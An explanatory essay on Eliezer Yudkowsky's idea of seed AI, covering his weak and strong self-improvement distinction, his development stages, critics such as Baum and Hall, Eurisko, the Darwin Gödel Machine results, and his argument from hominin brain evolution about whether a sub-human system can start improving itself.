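# Yudkowsky's seed AI: can a system below human level start improving itself?

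## What a seed AI is and how it was meant to develop

A seed AI is a computer program built to understand and rewrite itself, so that each gain in its intelligence helps it find the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), coined the term in the late 1990s. Programmers would write a fairly weak system, the seed, which would take over a growing share of the work of improving itself. How weak the seed could be matters a good deal. If a program has to match its makers before it can improve itself, people will see human-level AI before anything stronger, but otherwise they may get no such warning.

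The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Because the argument assumes a machine that beats everyone at everything, it doesn't cover one that designs well but does much else badly. Good had earlier set a looser condition in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to design a better one. Yudkowsky's version is closer to this, since he starts with a machine inferior to the people who build it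 and asks how it could improve.

### The definition and its dates

Yudkowsky gave an early definition of seed AI in *Re: AI* (1999), a mailing-list reply of 24 November 1999 to a contributor named Rob Harris, who had likened seed AI to the evolution of life. Yudkowsky wrote that he had invented the term, and that it meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture, the overall plan of how its parts fit together. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to develop nanotechnology. Two days later, in *Re: seed AI* (1999), he added that he had published the term more than eight months earlier, so by March 1999 at the latest.

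Harris asked how to make a program "understand" anything. Yudkowsky referred him to a scheme of four abilities: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Yudkowsky later summarised it in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), his book-length study of how to make such a system benevolent. A program represents a thing when it has data structures that can hold it. It notices the thing when it can tell a coherent representation from random numbers. It understands the thing when it can see what it is for and how it fits its surroundings. It invents the thing when it can start from a goal, such as rapid transportation, and arrive at a design, such as a bicycle. Each ability needs the one before it. A text editor that opens its own source file can represent the code but has none of the other three abilities.

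*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives the fuller account and defines a seed AI as an AI designed to understand itself, modify itself and improve itself recursively. Recursive self-improvement means that the system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. Yudkowsky was proposing this as a way of building AI. Evolution accumulated specialised machinery for a long time before it produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of task. A seed AI project would begin with crude parts that already form a complete mind, and would use whatever intelligence that mind has to help build the rest. He warned that this does not avoid the problem of general intelligence, since the method yields nothing until there is some intelligence to use. How much is needed differs between his texts.

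Yudkowsky announced the draft of the chapter on 21 April 2002, when the planned title of the book was *Real AI*. Scholars cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2007), *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, after the date of the book that contains it, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In July 2006, in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes* (2006), Yudkowsky told a correspondent that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote the chapter. For instance, he had stopped explaining intelligence by calling it complex, because calling something complex doesn't help predict anything unless one can say how it is complex. He still defended the chapter's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, which sets seed AI apart from related ideas.

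### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky divides any self-improving process into an improver, which does the work, and a content base, the material it works on. In weak self-improvement, the content builds on itself while the improver stays about as intelligent as it was. In strong self-improvement, the improver is part of the content, so changes to the content make the improver more intelligent.

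An optimizing compiler falls short of even the weak kind. It translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. It may make thousands of such changes, but the program still does the same thing in the same way. A compiler run on its own source code produces a faster compiler that performs exactly the same optimizations, so a second pass changes little or nothing.

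Ordinary machine learning is harder to classify. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, later one of the editors of the 2007 book, had sorted self-modification by depth. In the human brain, the low-level learning rules stay fixed, and a person learns better habits of learning on top of them. A different kind of brain could modify itself more deeply by adding new neurotransmitters, or more deeply still by rebuilding itself from different structures. In *Re: Seed AI milestones* (2002), Yudkowsky classed the human case, and learning processes generally, as weak and the other two as strong. A neural network in training fits the weak description well. A procedure that people wrote adjusts the network's internal numbers, and that procedure doesn't improve however good the network becomes at recognising cats. The network would meet the strong description if it redesigned the procedure.

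Yudkowsky's two main examples of the weak kind of self-improvement were human evolution and human culture. Culture accelerates because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, yet human brains have hardly changed. Calling culture weak is harder to defend. Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he saw no real distinction between the weak and strong kinds. Baum argued that language lets people hand down ways of thinking as well as facts, and that a discovery like the axiomatic method improves intelligence itself. Yudkowsky answered with what he called a cheap shot, challenging Baum to think his neurons into running at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200, or to think his mind onto a hundred times as much brain. Culture cannot make changes at that level, but a program with access to its own workings might, and Yudkowsky expected deeper changes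 to bring more power.

That answers about half of Baum's point. There is a layer that culture has never changed. But the improver in cultural progress has not stayed entirely constant either, since a person trained in statistics is better at improving knowledge than the same person untrained. The distinction holds up best as a difference in how much of the improving machinery can itself be improved.

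In 2002 Yudkowsky thought cultural growth was roughly exponential (by 2006 he would say only that it was accelerating), but he denied that a seed AI's growth had to follow the same curve. It might be slower at first, while the AI was poor at improving itself, and faster later, once it was good at it. He discussed the arithmetic of such growth in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

### How a gain returns to the part that produced it

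Strong self-improvement depends on a change in what shapes the AI's routines. Yudkowsky describes the process in general terms, but a memory routine can illustrate it. Given a problem, the routine fetches a stored concept that may be relevant. At first, only the programmers shape this routine. It may improve if they become better at their job, but it does not improve when the AI becomes smarter.

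Now the AI rewrites the lookup routine, and the new version finds concepts faster. Because the routine is now partly the AI's own work, anything that makes the AI a better designer can also lead to a better routine. Suppose the programmers next upgrade the AI's planning. The AI can then find and fix a fault in the routine that it missed before, an improvement that none of the programmers wrote. Yudkowsky called this process, in which the AI gradually takes over its own parts, "self-encapsulation".

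Faster lookup might make the AI a slightly better programmer, able to find something else to fix, but the help may be too slight to lead to a third round. Yudkowsky expected these further gains to be minor compared with the programmers' work while the AI had taken over only a few small parts of it. As the AI takes over more, a gain in one part can lead to improvements in more of the others.

In Yudkowsky's model, computational subsystems such as memory lookup give rise to cognitive talents, which combine with acquired expertise to produce competence in a particular field, such as programming. In ordinary learning, competence improves only expertise. Someone who is good at chess, for example, finds it easier to learn more chess. A seed AI could also use its programming skill to improve its talents and eventually the underlying subsystems, though each deeper level would require a more advanced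 intelligence.

### The stages of development

The 2002 chapter describes a seed AI's progress on several scales, because a system can be far along on one and barely started on another. Three of the scales have four stages each.

| Stage | What the AI understands of its own code | Whether its improvements run out | How much the programmers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can alter code without altering the method the code carries out | Yes: it has a few rigid routines, and they find nothing more after one thorough pass | Nearly everything; the AI adds no more than an ordinary optimizing compiler would |
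| Second | It can alter the method to suit simple beliefs about what the code is for | More computing finds more, but at exponential cost for steady gains, and only of limited kinds | Most of it; the AI improves a handful of parts without noticeably speeding the project |
| Third | It can connect simple measures of usefulness to particular algorithms, and so could invent and test new ones | There is usually something minor left to fix, but only the programmers open up new kinds of improvement | They supply almost all the creativity; the AI does a significant share of the labour |
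| Fourth | It can trace a line from what intelligence is, through its own thinking, down to the source code | Its own improvements sometimes make it clever enough to see new kinds | They and the AI make the same sorts of improvement, but they are better at it or have more time |

The lookup routine illustrates the first scale. Suppose the AI keeps its concepts in one long list and searches from the top. At the first stage, it can make each step of the search faster, but it still goes through the list in order. At the second stage, it understands that the list exists so that concepts can be found, and replaces it with an index that does the same job. Yudkowsky's own example of the second stage is recognizing what two different ways of storing the same data have in common, which he thought no AI in 2002 could do unaided.

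At the third stage, the AI has measures to guide its changes. For a lookup routine, Yudkowsky suggests measuring how fast a concept comes to mind and how useful it proves. The AI could devise a new search method, run it and compare the scores. By the fourth stage, it has some idea of what remembering contributes to thinking. It might work out that when it is stuck it needs remote analogies rather than close matches, then invent a way to find them and fit it into the rest of its mind. Yudkowsky warns at both stages that an algorithm the AI invents may not be better than what the programmers had already written.

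The same routine gives a rougher test on the second scale. An AI at the second stage could search all night for better settings and gain a little speed, but the next small gain would take many times as much computing. Better recall would sometimes let an AI at the fourth stage think of a change, perhaps to a quite different part of itself, that it could not have thought of before.

On the remaining scale, overall intelligence, he names three levels. In tool-level AI, the programmers either specify the behaviour directly or choose a method by which the program learns in a single domain. Prehuman AI is a working mind of sorts, with some parts that people would recognise, but its intelligence is not a significant subset of human intelligence. He gives the example of a general kitchen robot, which might be a "prehuman chef", while a toaster oven is not. Infrahuman AI has the same basic character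 as human intelligence but is substantially weaker overall, though it may excel in a few fields. His suggested test for it is whether people who talk to it recognise a mind at the other end.

Yudkowsky deliberately left the highest stages off these scales because AI researchers at the time treated talk of human equivalence as nearly taboo. He said that in those stages the AI would do as much of the work as the programmers and then more, and that at some point each round of improvements would enable it to find the next without human help.

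In *Milestones for GISAI* (2001), Yudkowsky described three overlapping phases in developing a seed AI. In the first, the programmers try to achieve general intelligence while the AI modifies itself unintelligently in the background. He modeled this self-modification on Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program of rules of thumb that could modify other rules and themselves. Eurisko spliced and mutated pieces of its own code, discarded whatever crashed and kept running. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls it in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. In the second phase, the AI uses its general intelligence to understand and rewrite its own design. In the third, which is more like teaching than programming, the AI's skills, especially its design skills, rise to human level. At some point, a "hard takeoff" might occur, in which the AI keeps improving with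 little further human input until it is well past human intelligence.

Yudkowsky expected all this soon. In *Re: Posthuman Politics* he put the most likely date for the Singularity, his word for the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, at 2008 to 2010, with the odds falling below 5% at 2005 and 2020. In *Re: When Singularity?*, from January 2002, he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely. These forecasts, which were for the Singularity rather than the first seed AI, were wrong.

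### A sense for code

Yudkowsky thought an AI could become better than people at programming before it matched them in general. Part of his case was that optimizing compilers often beat people at tuning machine instructions, even though they understand nothing, because they are fast and never get bored. He argued that an AI with even a little understanding could work just as tirelessly on larger questions of design. He expected it to start by improving small parts of itself, using clear measures of success that the programmers supplied, which is work people find too dull to do well.

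Yudkowsky's bolder idea is that an AI could have a sensory modality for code. By a sensory modality he means a module that does for some domain what the visual cortex does for sight: it holds the raw material, picks out the higher-level features and passes them on in a form that thought can use. People have no such module for code. Yudkowsky compares the human programmer to a blind painter who lacks even a visual cortex and paints one pixel at a time, and he blames this for how easily software breaks. An AI with the modality would perceive the structure of a program directly, whether in a simple teaching language, the language of its own source code or the machine code underneath. It might see a wasteful loop in the lookup routine as readily as a person sees a crooked picture. He argued that such an AI might program better than people even if its general intelligence were relatively primitive.

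Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's abilities need not rise together is fair, but programmers would first have to build the sense for code, which by his own account they lack themselves. Vision took a very long time to evolve, and Yudkowsky makes his proposal conditional on programmers mastering how sensory modalities work. Seeing code clearly is also different from knowing which changes to it would make a mind more intelligent. An AI could make its memory lookup flawless, for example, without getting better at deciding what to remember. That second kind of knowledge belongs to the fourth stage of his first scale, and a sense for code does not supply it.

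## Whether self-improvement can start below human level

It is easy to believe that a program weaker than its programmers could fix some of its own faults. It is harder to believe that such fixes could make up a large share of its progress, and harder still that they could continue if the programmers stopped work. Yudkowsky consistently thought a weaker AI could help improve itself, and in the stages he described in 2002, its share of the work can grow large. His statements about whether an AI could continue alone vary a good deal, partly because he wrote the three texts for different purposes.

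### What Yudkowsky said in 2001, 2002 and 2013

Yudkowsky's boldest wording is also his earliest, in the 2001 book on benevolent AI, where he assumed that an "open-ended buildup of complexity" could begin in self-modifying systems "without general intelligence". He listed this as a cautious assumption for someone designing a safe AI, not as a forecast that a very stupid program could take off by itself. Forecasters, he wrote, should cautiously assume the opposite, that takeoff requires nearly human intelligence. He compared the two assumptions to plans for a toll bridge. Whoever estimates the revenue should assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer should assume ten times as much, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

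Yudkowsky did forecast in the same book that takeoff would be extremely fast, but that concerns how quickly an AI improves once it starts and leaves open how intelligent it has to be first. He also admitted that a designer could be too cautious. If the starting system were stupid enough, he wasn't sure that any programming or training could give it a benevolence that would last beyond human intelligence.

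Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter, which proposed a way to build AI, called for a more capable starting system. He wrote that nobody could rely on exponential growth from an unintelligent core, and he had no idea at what point an AI could continue improving on its own. He compared the process to a row of dominoes, because the size of an improvement matters less than whether it leads to another. He planned to aim for general cognition first, as a precondition for this domino effect. But he also wrote that, in theory, general cognition "might not be required", because evolution had managed without it. This disturbed him because he saw no way to give such a system anything like human morality.

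By 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to guess how capable an AI must be to start an intelligence explosion. His median estimate in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is much more capable than an improved optimizing compiler but significantly less capable than a "fast parallel von Neumann". John von Neumann was an exceptionally able mathematician who helped found computer science, and the phrase describes an AI with his ability that explores AI design more deeply and widely than human designers have. Yudkowsky treats this AI as a practical upper limit because, he reasoned, if it couldn't build something better than itself, people couldn't either.

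This is a very wide range, and he said he based the estimate mostly on ignorance. A system could be significantly weaker than a fast parallel von Neumann and still be cleverer than almost everyone alive. The median therefore doesn't put the starting point below human level, and his claim that it could be there depends on a separate argument.

### The argument from natural selection

Natural selection produced people who can write papers on computer science, although it cannot write one itself. It works by mutation, recombination and the survival of whatever leaves more descendants, without foresight. So, in principle, a process can design a human-level mind without being intelligent.

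Natural selection made up for this with an enormous search. Yudkowsky cites an estimate by Eric Baum, who criticized his views on weak and strong self-improvement, that 10^30 to 10^40 organisms lived before humans appeared. The true number needed could be far higher, because nobody is around to count the planets where evolution failed. Programs that imitate evolution show how much the amount of search matters. Some search a hundred times more efficiently than the simplest versions and can design good radio antennas, but in 2013 Yudkowsky thought designing a spider's brain was far beyond them.

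Human engineers try far fewer designs than natural selection does and choose them far better. They have beaten it at particular tasks in a tiny fraction of the time. For example, a Saturn V rocket outdoes a falcon. Yudkowsky thought it quite plausible that engineers could build a human-level mind too. In some sixty years of trying, neither they nor the AI algorithms of the day had started an intelligence explosion.

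Yudkowsky thought an AI could fall between natural selection and a human computer scientist. It could be less intelligent than the computer scientist but make many more attempts, and it would need far fewer attempts than natural selection because it would choose them better. It could also use each gain immediately to look for the next, which neither natural selection nor human engineers have been able to do. Natural selection, for example, did not use the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan further mutations. Yudkowsky concluded that an AI might not need to be much more intelligent than natural selection to build something significantly better than itself.

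The argument shows that search can substitute for intelligence, but it doesn't show how much search a little intelligence saves. On the low estimate of 10^30 organisms, an AI that chose so well that it needed only one trial for every trillion organisms would still have 10^18 designs to test. At one second each, a million machines would take about 30,000 years. This calculation overestimates the work for a real seed AI, which would start from what its programmers had built and not from the first living cell. Still, an AI could be well above natural selection and well below human engineers in design ability, and make no real progress in any practical length of time.

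Yudkowsky himself gives the opposing case, suggesting that mice would have a hard time doing better than chance at modifying mice. If the same is true of AI, a weak system contributes little however long it runs, and programmers must keep improving it until it can do computer science about as well as they can.

He also thought any single new system was unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers regularly build programs that search more than any equally intelligent program before them, and none had set one off. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures. After 20 failures, for example, the chance is about 5%. The rule also gives about a 49% chance of at least one success in the next 20 trials, and Yudkowsky did think an explosion was much more likely at some point in the coming decades than at the next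 attempt. But the rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown, nonzero chance of success. If mouse-level systems can't improve themselves, building more of them won't help, and we can't tell from the number of failures alone whether that is the case.

### Building an equal and improving without limit

In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist John Storrs Hall made a distinction that weakens one of Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky had written in 2002 that it was biological chauvinism to suppose that people could build an AI as intelligent as themselves but that this AI could never learn to improve its own code. Hall pointed out that an AI able to build its equal might not be able to improve without limit. It might build another AI of the same level, which builds another, with no gain. He also questioned whether speed would be enough. A sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might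 simply get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might take off.

Hall's argument against starting with a weak system is similar to the case of the mice. Chimpanzees learn a good deal, he argued, but they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they work on it. He still thought unlimited improvement was possible, because the scientific community seems to achieve it. One scientist may get stuck on a wrong idea for life, but others try different ones. He thought the average person may fall just short of the necessary level, and concluded that a takeoff would require a whole community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist.

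That condition applies only to improving without limit, so weaker systems could still improve themselves a good deal before they stop. The chimpanzees are also a poor test of a seed AI because they can't program or read their own design. In a footnote to the 2013 report, Yudkowsky raised a closer case, an AI with roughly the general intelligence of *Homo erectus* but an exceptional talent for programming. Blind evolution got from *Homo erectus* to modern humans, so he thought it far from obvious that a sped-up AI of this kind couldn't make the same advance.

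In 2007 such a combination looked unlikely. Hall expected the first human-level AIs to work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then one of the least developed parts of the field. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, so Yudkowsky's example is now much less far-fetched.

### Eurisko

Lenat's Eurisko, whose rules of thumb could rewrite one another, was the most promising early attempt at self-improvement. His previous program, AM, had looked for interesting ideas in mathematics by following rules he had written. Lenat used Eurisko to design his fleet for a tournament of the space-war game *Traveller*, and he won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the rules had changed.

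Lenat regularly reviewed Eurisko's results, threw out rules he thought bad and rewarded the ones he liked. In 1983 he credited the first victory about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. That is a large share for a program without general intelligence, but it refers to designing a fleet rather than self-improvement, and Eurisko did not change the programming language beneath its rules. In 2002 Yudkowsky called the results of AM and Eurisko significant and unprecedented, if perhaps mildly exaggerated, and was surprised that later researchers had hardly reused the design.

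The two programs came closer than any others to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but both eventually "ran out of steam", as Hall put it. He argued that each structure a program builds gives it more material to combine, so it has more possible next steps to search, and it soon bogs down without a better way of choosing among them. Evolution faced the same difficulty and still got past single-celled life. Hall took this as a sign that there is some way around the problem, but he could not say what it was.

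### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides much better measurements. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. The experiment started with a single coding agent, which combined a language model (a neural network trained to produce text and code) with an ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The agent's only tools at first were a command line and a crude file editor. It could rewrite the program around the model but not the model itself.

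In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then writes this into a copy of its own code. The new agent takes a programming test and joins the archive if it can still edit code. The main experiments ran for 80 rounds, with these results:

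| Version | SWE-bench (real problems from Python projects) | Polyglot (exercises in several languages, sample of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the best agent so far has offspring | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest working agent has offspring | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The score on the full Polyglot test rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view part of a file, replace a few words without rewriting the whole file, and make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

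The comparison most relevant to seed AI is between the full system, in which improved agents make further changes, and a fixed version, in which the starting agent makes every change. The fixed version is weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because the agent making the changes never gets better, but it still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. The full system gained 11 points more, and 51.3% of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5% for the fixed version. This is evidence of strong self-improvement, although the full run cost about $22,000 and the fixed one about $10,000, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra computing.

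Progress in the version with the fixed improver tapered off quickly. The full system was still ahead when its run ended after about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have gone further. They expect the language model to limit what the system can do, and on Polyglot the choice of model made a large difference. The agents there used o3-mini. When the researchers put Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unimproved starting agent, it scored 32.0%, slightly more than o3-mini had reached after 80 rounds of self-modification. Replacing the starting agent with the evolved one added only 1.3 points. On SWE-bench, however, the evolved agent scored 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model.

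Besides the language model, the system had other fixed parts that people had written: the rule for choosing parents, the step that diagnosed failures and the tests. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made one of these editable by letting the agent edit the code for the procedure that proposes and writes changes. In programming, this brought no advantage over a fixed procedure, although the score on the whole Polyglot test rose from 8.4% to 26.7%.

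The new freedom helped more in other fields. The system's score at predicting which papers machine-learning conferences had accepted rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for a reviewer program built by people. The starting agent scored 0% only because it failed to give its answers in the required format, but when the researchers kept the improvement procedure fixed, the typical run stayed at 0%. When they instead adapted the older Darwin Gödel Machine to the task by hand, it reached 59%, and the difference from 71% was not statistically significant. So for this one task, the system redesigned the improver about as well as people did.

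The procedures it developed, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, also carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, where the original procedure had made no progress in a typical run of 50 rounds. This is a small-scale version of the loop Yudkowsky described. However, the language model and the tests stayed fixed throughout, and the rule for choosing parents was also fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

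Others have changed different parts of the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform, and Live-SWE-agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem.

### What counts as below human level

Such agents are hard to compare with people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write code in many languages faster than any programmer, but the starting agent built on it failed four out of five SWE-bench problems, even though people had checked that all of them were solvable. In 2002 Yudkowsky described a mind's abilities as a surface with hills and spikes, and saw no reason for an AI's surface to be shaped like a human's. He added that a spike in learning or self-improvement tends to raise the rest of the surface.

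Self-improvement depends on how well the system does each job involved, compared with the people who would otherwise do it. The jobs are finding out what is going wrong, deciding what to try, writing the change and judging whether it helped. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents were good enough to write the changes, but another model did the diagnosis and people supplied the standard of success. An AI may write code better than any of its makers and still depend on them because it is bad at another of these jobs or lacks access to the part that most needs work.

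On this evidence, a system whose general ability is below human level can improve itself, as even Eurisko did. It can also do most of the redesign of one layer of itself, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did with the program around its language model. The benefit to the whole system varies widely, judging by the difference between the Polyglot and SWE-bench results. None of these programs shows that such a system can keep improving without people. Eurisko stalled even with Lenat's help, and the later agents could not change the models they ran on.

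Because AI abilities are uneven, the arrival of human-level AI is also a less useful warning of self-improvement. People who wait for a machine that equals them at everything could overlook one that still fails at simple tasks but is good enough at every job self-improvement requires. Programming scores alone could make self-improvement seem closer than it is, since the score on SWE-bench rose by 30 points while the language model did not change.

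## What human evolution is supposed to show

The programs built so far don't show how far self-improvement can go. Yudkowsky's main evidence on that point comes from the only process that has ever produced human intelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he looks at the hominins, the group made up of humans and the extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees. His argument runs roughly as follows:

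1. Natural selection worked in essentially the same way throughout the evolution of mammals. Nothing in that time changed its method as the appearance of sex had done much earlier.
2. Hominin intelligence kept rising, and there is no sign that each further step took ten times as long as the one before.
3. So the returns on improving minds, meaning the intelligence gained for a given amount of selection, did not fall sharply on the way to human level.
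4. There is no known reason for them to fall sharply just above it. People have obvious room for improvement, since most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.
5. Natural selection did not become any cleverer as hominins did, but a self-improving AI would. If it can make real progress at all, its progress should speed up.

In Yudkowsky's own terms, evolution was weak self-improvement and the AI's would be strong. The fossils bear only on the second and third points.

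### The fossil evidence

Yudkowsky puts about 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, and *Homo erectus*, a larger-brained maker of stone tools. He puts another 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans. If the second step had taken ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 32 million years. These figures are rough. The oldest known *Australopithecus* fossils are about 4.2 million years old, so the first interval was probably closer to two million years, but this doesn't affect the argument.

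These intervals mean little unless the two steps were comparable gains in intelligence, and nobody can measure that directly. Yudkowsky relies on brain size, preserved tools and campfires, and the shape of the throat, which affects speech. He admits that this is partly hand-waving, but he thinks the record looks like steady or slightly accelerating growth.

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works, because evolution can enlarge an organ quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. The fourfold increase is also evidence against the idea that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware.

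He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, the lower energy use would have persisted and the brain would have shrunk. Hominin brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy it used.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested the trend in brain size much more carefully in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They compiled 285 measurements of skull capacity covering about seven million years, and repeated their analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree to allow for uncertain dates, body weights and relationships. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether brains grew gradually or in bursts separated by long pauses. Püschel and colleagues found that brains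 grew gradually within individual species, after allowing for body size, and grew faster in later species. The correlation between how recently a species lived and how fast its brain grew was 0.74.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that there was no slowdown, at least in brain size, but it makes the cause harder to identify. Püschel and colleagues reject one constant, long-term pressure as the driver of the growth, and Püschel told Big Think that selection seems to have differed between lineages in strength and duration. Acceleration would also fit a feedback loop between brain size and social life, culture, technology or language. Faster growth could therefore mean that selection on brains became stronger, not that brains remained as easy to improve.

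Yudkowsky's other evidence is that no rival species is close behind us. If returns had fallen sharply, he argues, the leading species would have slowed down and others would have nearly caught up. For example, chimpanzees might have developed a simple form of language while hominins were still evolving grammar. He contrasts this with poison, which millions of species have without any one of them dominating.

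Neanderthals are an awkward case for Yudkowsky. Their brains were about as large as ours or larger, and grew fastest of all the species that Püschel and colleagues studied. They died out only about 40,000 years ago, so the gap we see today between humans and other species is partly due to extinction. But chimpanzees, the comparison he mainly uses, did fall far behind.

### What the spread of a mutation can show

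Yudkowsky uses population genetics to argue that the gains cannot have become tiny. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers an advantage *s*, so that they leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as average. When *s* is small and the population is large, the mutation has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone. If it does, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

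For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 2 × 0.03, or 6%. The time is 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. Yudkowsky had already used this example in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), where he called a 3% advantage "pretty darned large" for a mutation. Smaller advantages do much worse:

| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years, at 25 per generation |
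|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

A mutation with the smallest of these advantages would need longer to spread than the whole period since *Homo erectus*. If the typical advantage fell by a factor of ten and mutations appeared at the same rate, a tenth as many would spread and each would add a tenth as much, so the total gain would fall by a factor of 100. Hominins did evolve, so Yudkowsky concludes that the advantage per mutation must have stayed fairly large.

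He uses the same reasoning to answer the objection that selection on brains intensified. On this view, selection may have become a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, so that the last step to humans took as much selection as all earlier brain evolution. Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably became stronger, because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their success depended on them. But every mutation that spread still had to bring a worthwhile advantage, so much more selection would have produced much more improvement, and the gap between human and chimpanzee minds would be larger than it looks. He concedes that the apparent acceleration may be due entirely to stronger selection, while returns only held steady.

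Even very strong selection could not have built a new brain from scratch in the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, which Yudkowsky puts at a few hundred thousand generations. A mutation that helps only those who already have a second mutation cannot spread until the second is common. If each such step takes 875 generations, 300,000 generations allow about 340 steps in a row, although unrelated mutations can spread at the same time. This is how Yudkowsky explains why a human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

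The weak point is that the formulas deal with offspring, not intelligence. If hominins preferred the mates who seemed cleverest, a very small gain in intelligence could have brought many more children. Yudkowsky accepts that such sexual selection would inflate the reproductive benefit of intelligence, and that we should then expect less from similar gains in an AI, which has no such advantage from being slightly cleverer than its neighbours. He still thinks only a "baroque" reading of the evidence would find diminishing returns.

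But ordinary competition can inflate rewards too. A slight lead may be enough to win a contest for food, allies or status, and Yudkowsky himself says people competed largely with their brains. Each new mutation could therefore have added less intelligence than the last while the reproductive advantage stayed high. The formulas show that brains remained worth improving for hominins, but they don't show that brains remained easy to improve.

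### From evolution to engineering

Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution at every stage, because they can plan ahead. Engineers make wheels easily, but evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, because a partly finished wheel is usually no use to an animal. He finds evolution's head start of hundreds of millions of years less daunting because a single good mutation takes 875 generations to spread.

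He then imagines that engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*. He would be astonished if they needed another ninety years to reach human level, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to complete the first stage and less than two million to complete the second. He compares the second stage to the icing on a cake, because engineers who had completed the first would already have built nearly every major part of a human brain.

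Yudkowsky grants that engineers might find the first stage far easier than evolution did and the second only slightly easier, but he sees no evidence for that pattern. If it happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, much as chess programs beat people without thinking the way people do.

AI has developed abilities in a very different order from animals. Programs could write essays and computer code well before robots could handle objects as deftly as an ape. If no AI ever resembles *Homo erectus*, the short time evolution spent on the last stage is a poor guide to how long engineers will need.

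### Brains or culture

Humans achieve more than chimpanzees partly because there are many more of us and because we use language to build on what others have learned. A person who grew up alone would not discover electricity. If beginning to accumulate knowledge was a one-time step for our ancestors, an AI with a better brain might gain much less than the gap between chimpanzee and human achievements suggests.

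Yudkowsky replies that culture depends on individual intelligence. He thinks chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could pass skills directly from brain to brain. He also doubts that humans are far past the threshold. We can describe a skill to one another but cannot copy it whole, whereas AIs might duplicate themselves and share complete skills. He acknowledges that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing, but notes that the gains after the printing press seem to have been larger than those after speech or writing.

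There might instead be a threshold of general ability beyond which a mind can understand anything that can be understood. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing, since many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With unlimited time and paper, they could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand, step by step, and still not understand it. He is willing to believe that hominins crossed some important thresholds, but is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

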